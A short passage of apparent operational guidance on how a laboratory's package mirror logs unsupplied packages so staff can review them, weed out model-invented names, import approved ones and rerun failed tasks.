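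The mirror can record the names of packages it could not supply, and staff can review them before the next import. They should remove names that a model has invented and check that the others fit the task. Once the approved packages have been imported, tasks that failed without them can run again. With weekly imports this could take a week, so a laboratory that runs many such tasks may find daily imports worthwhile.
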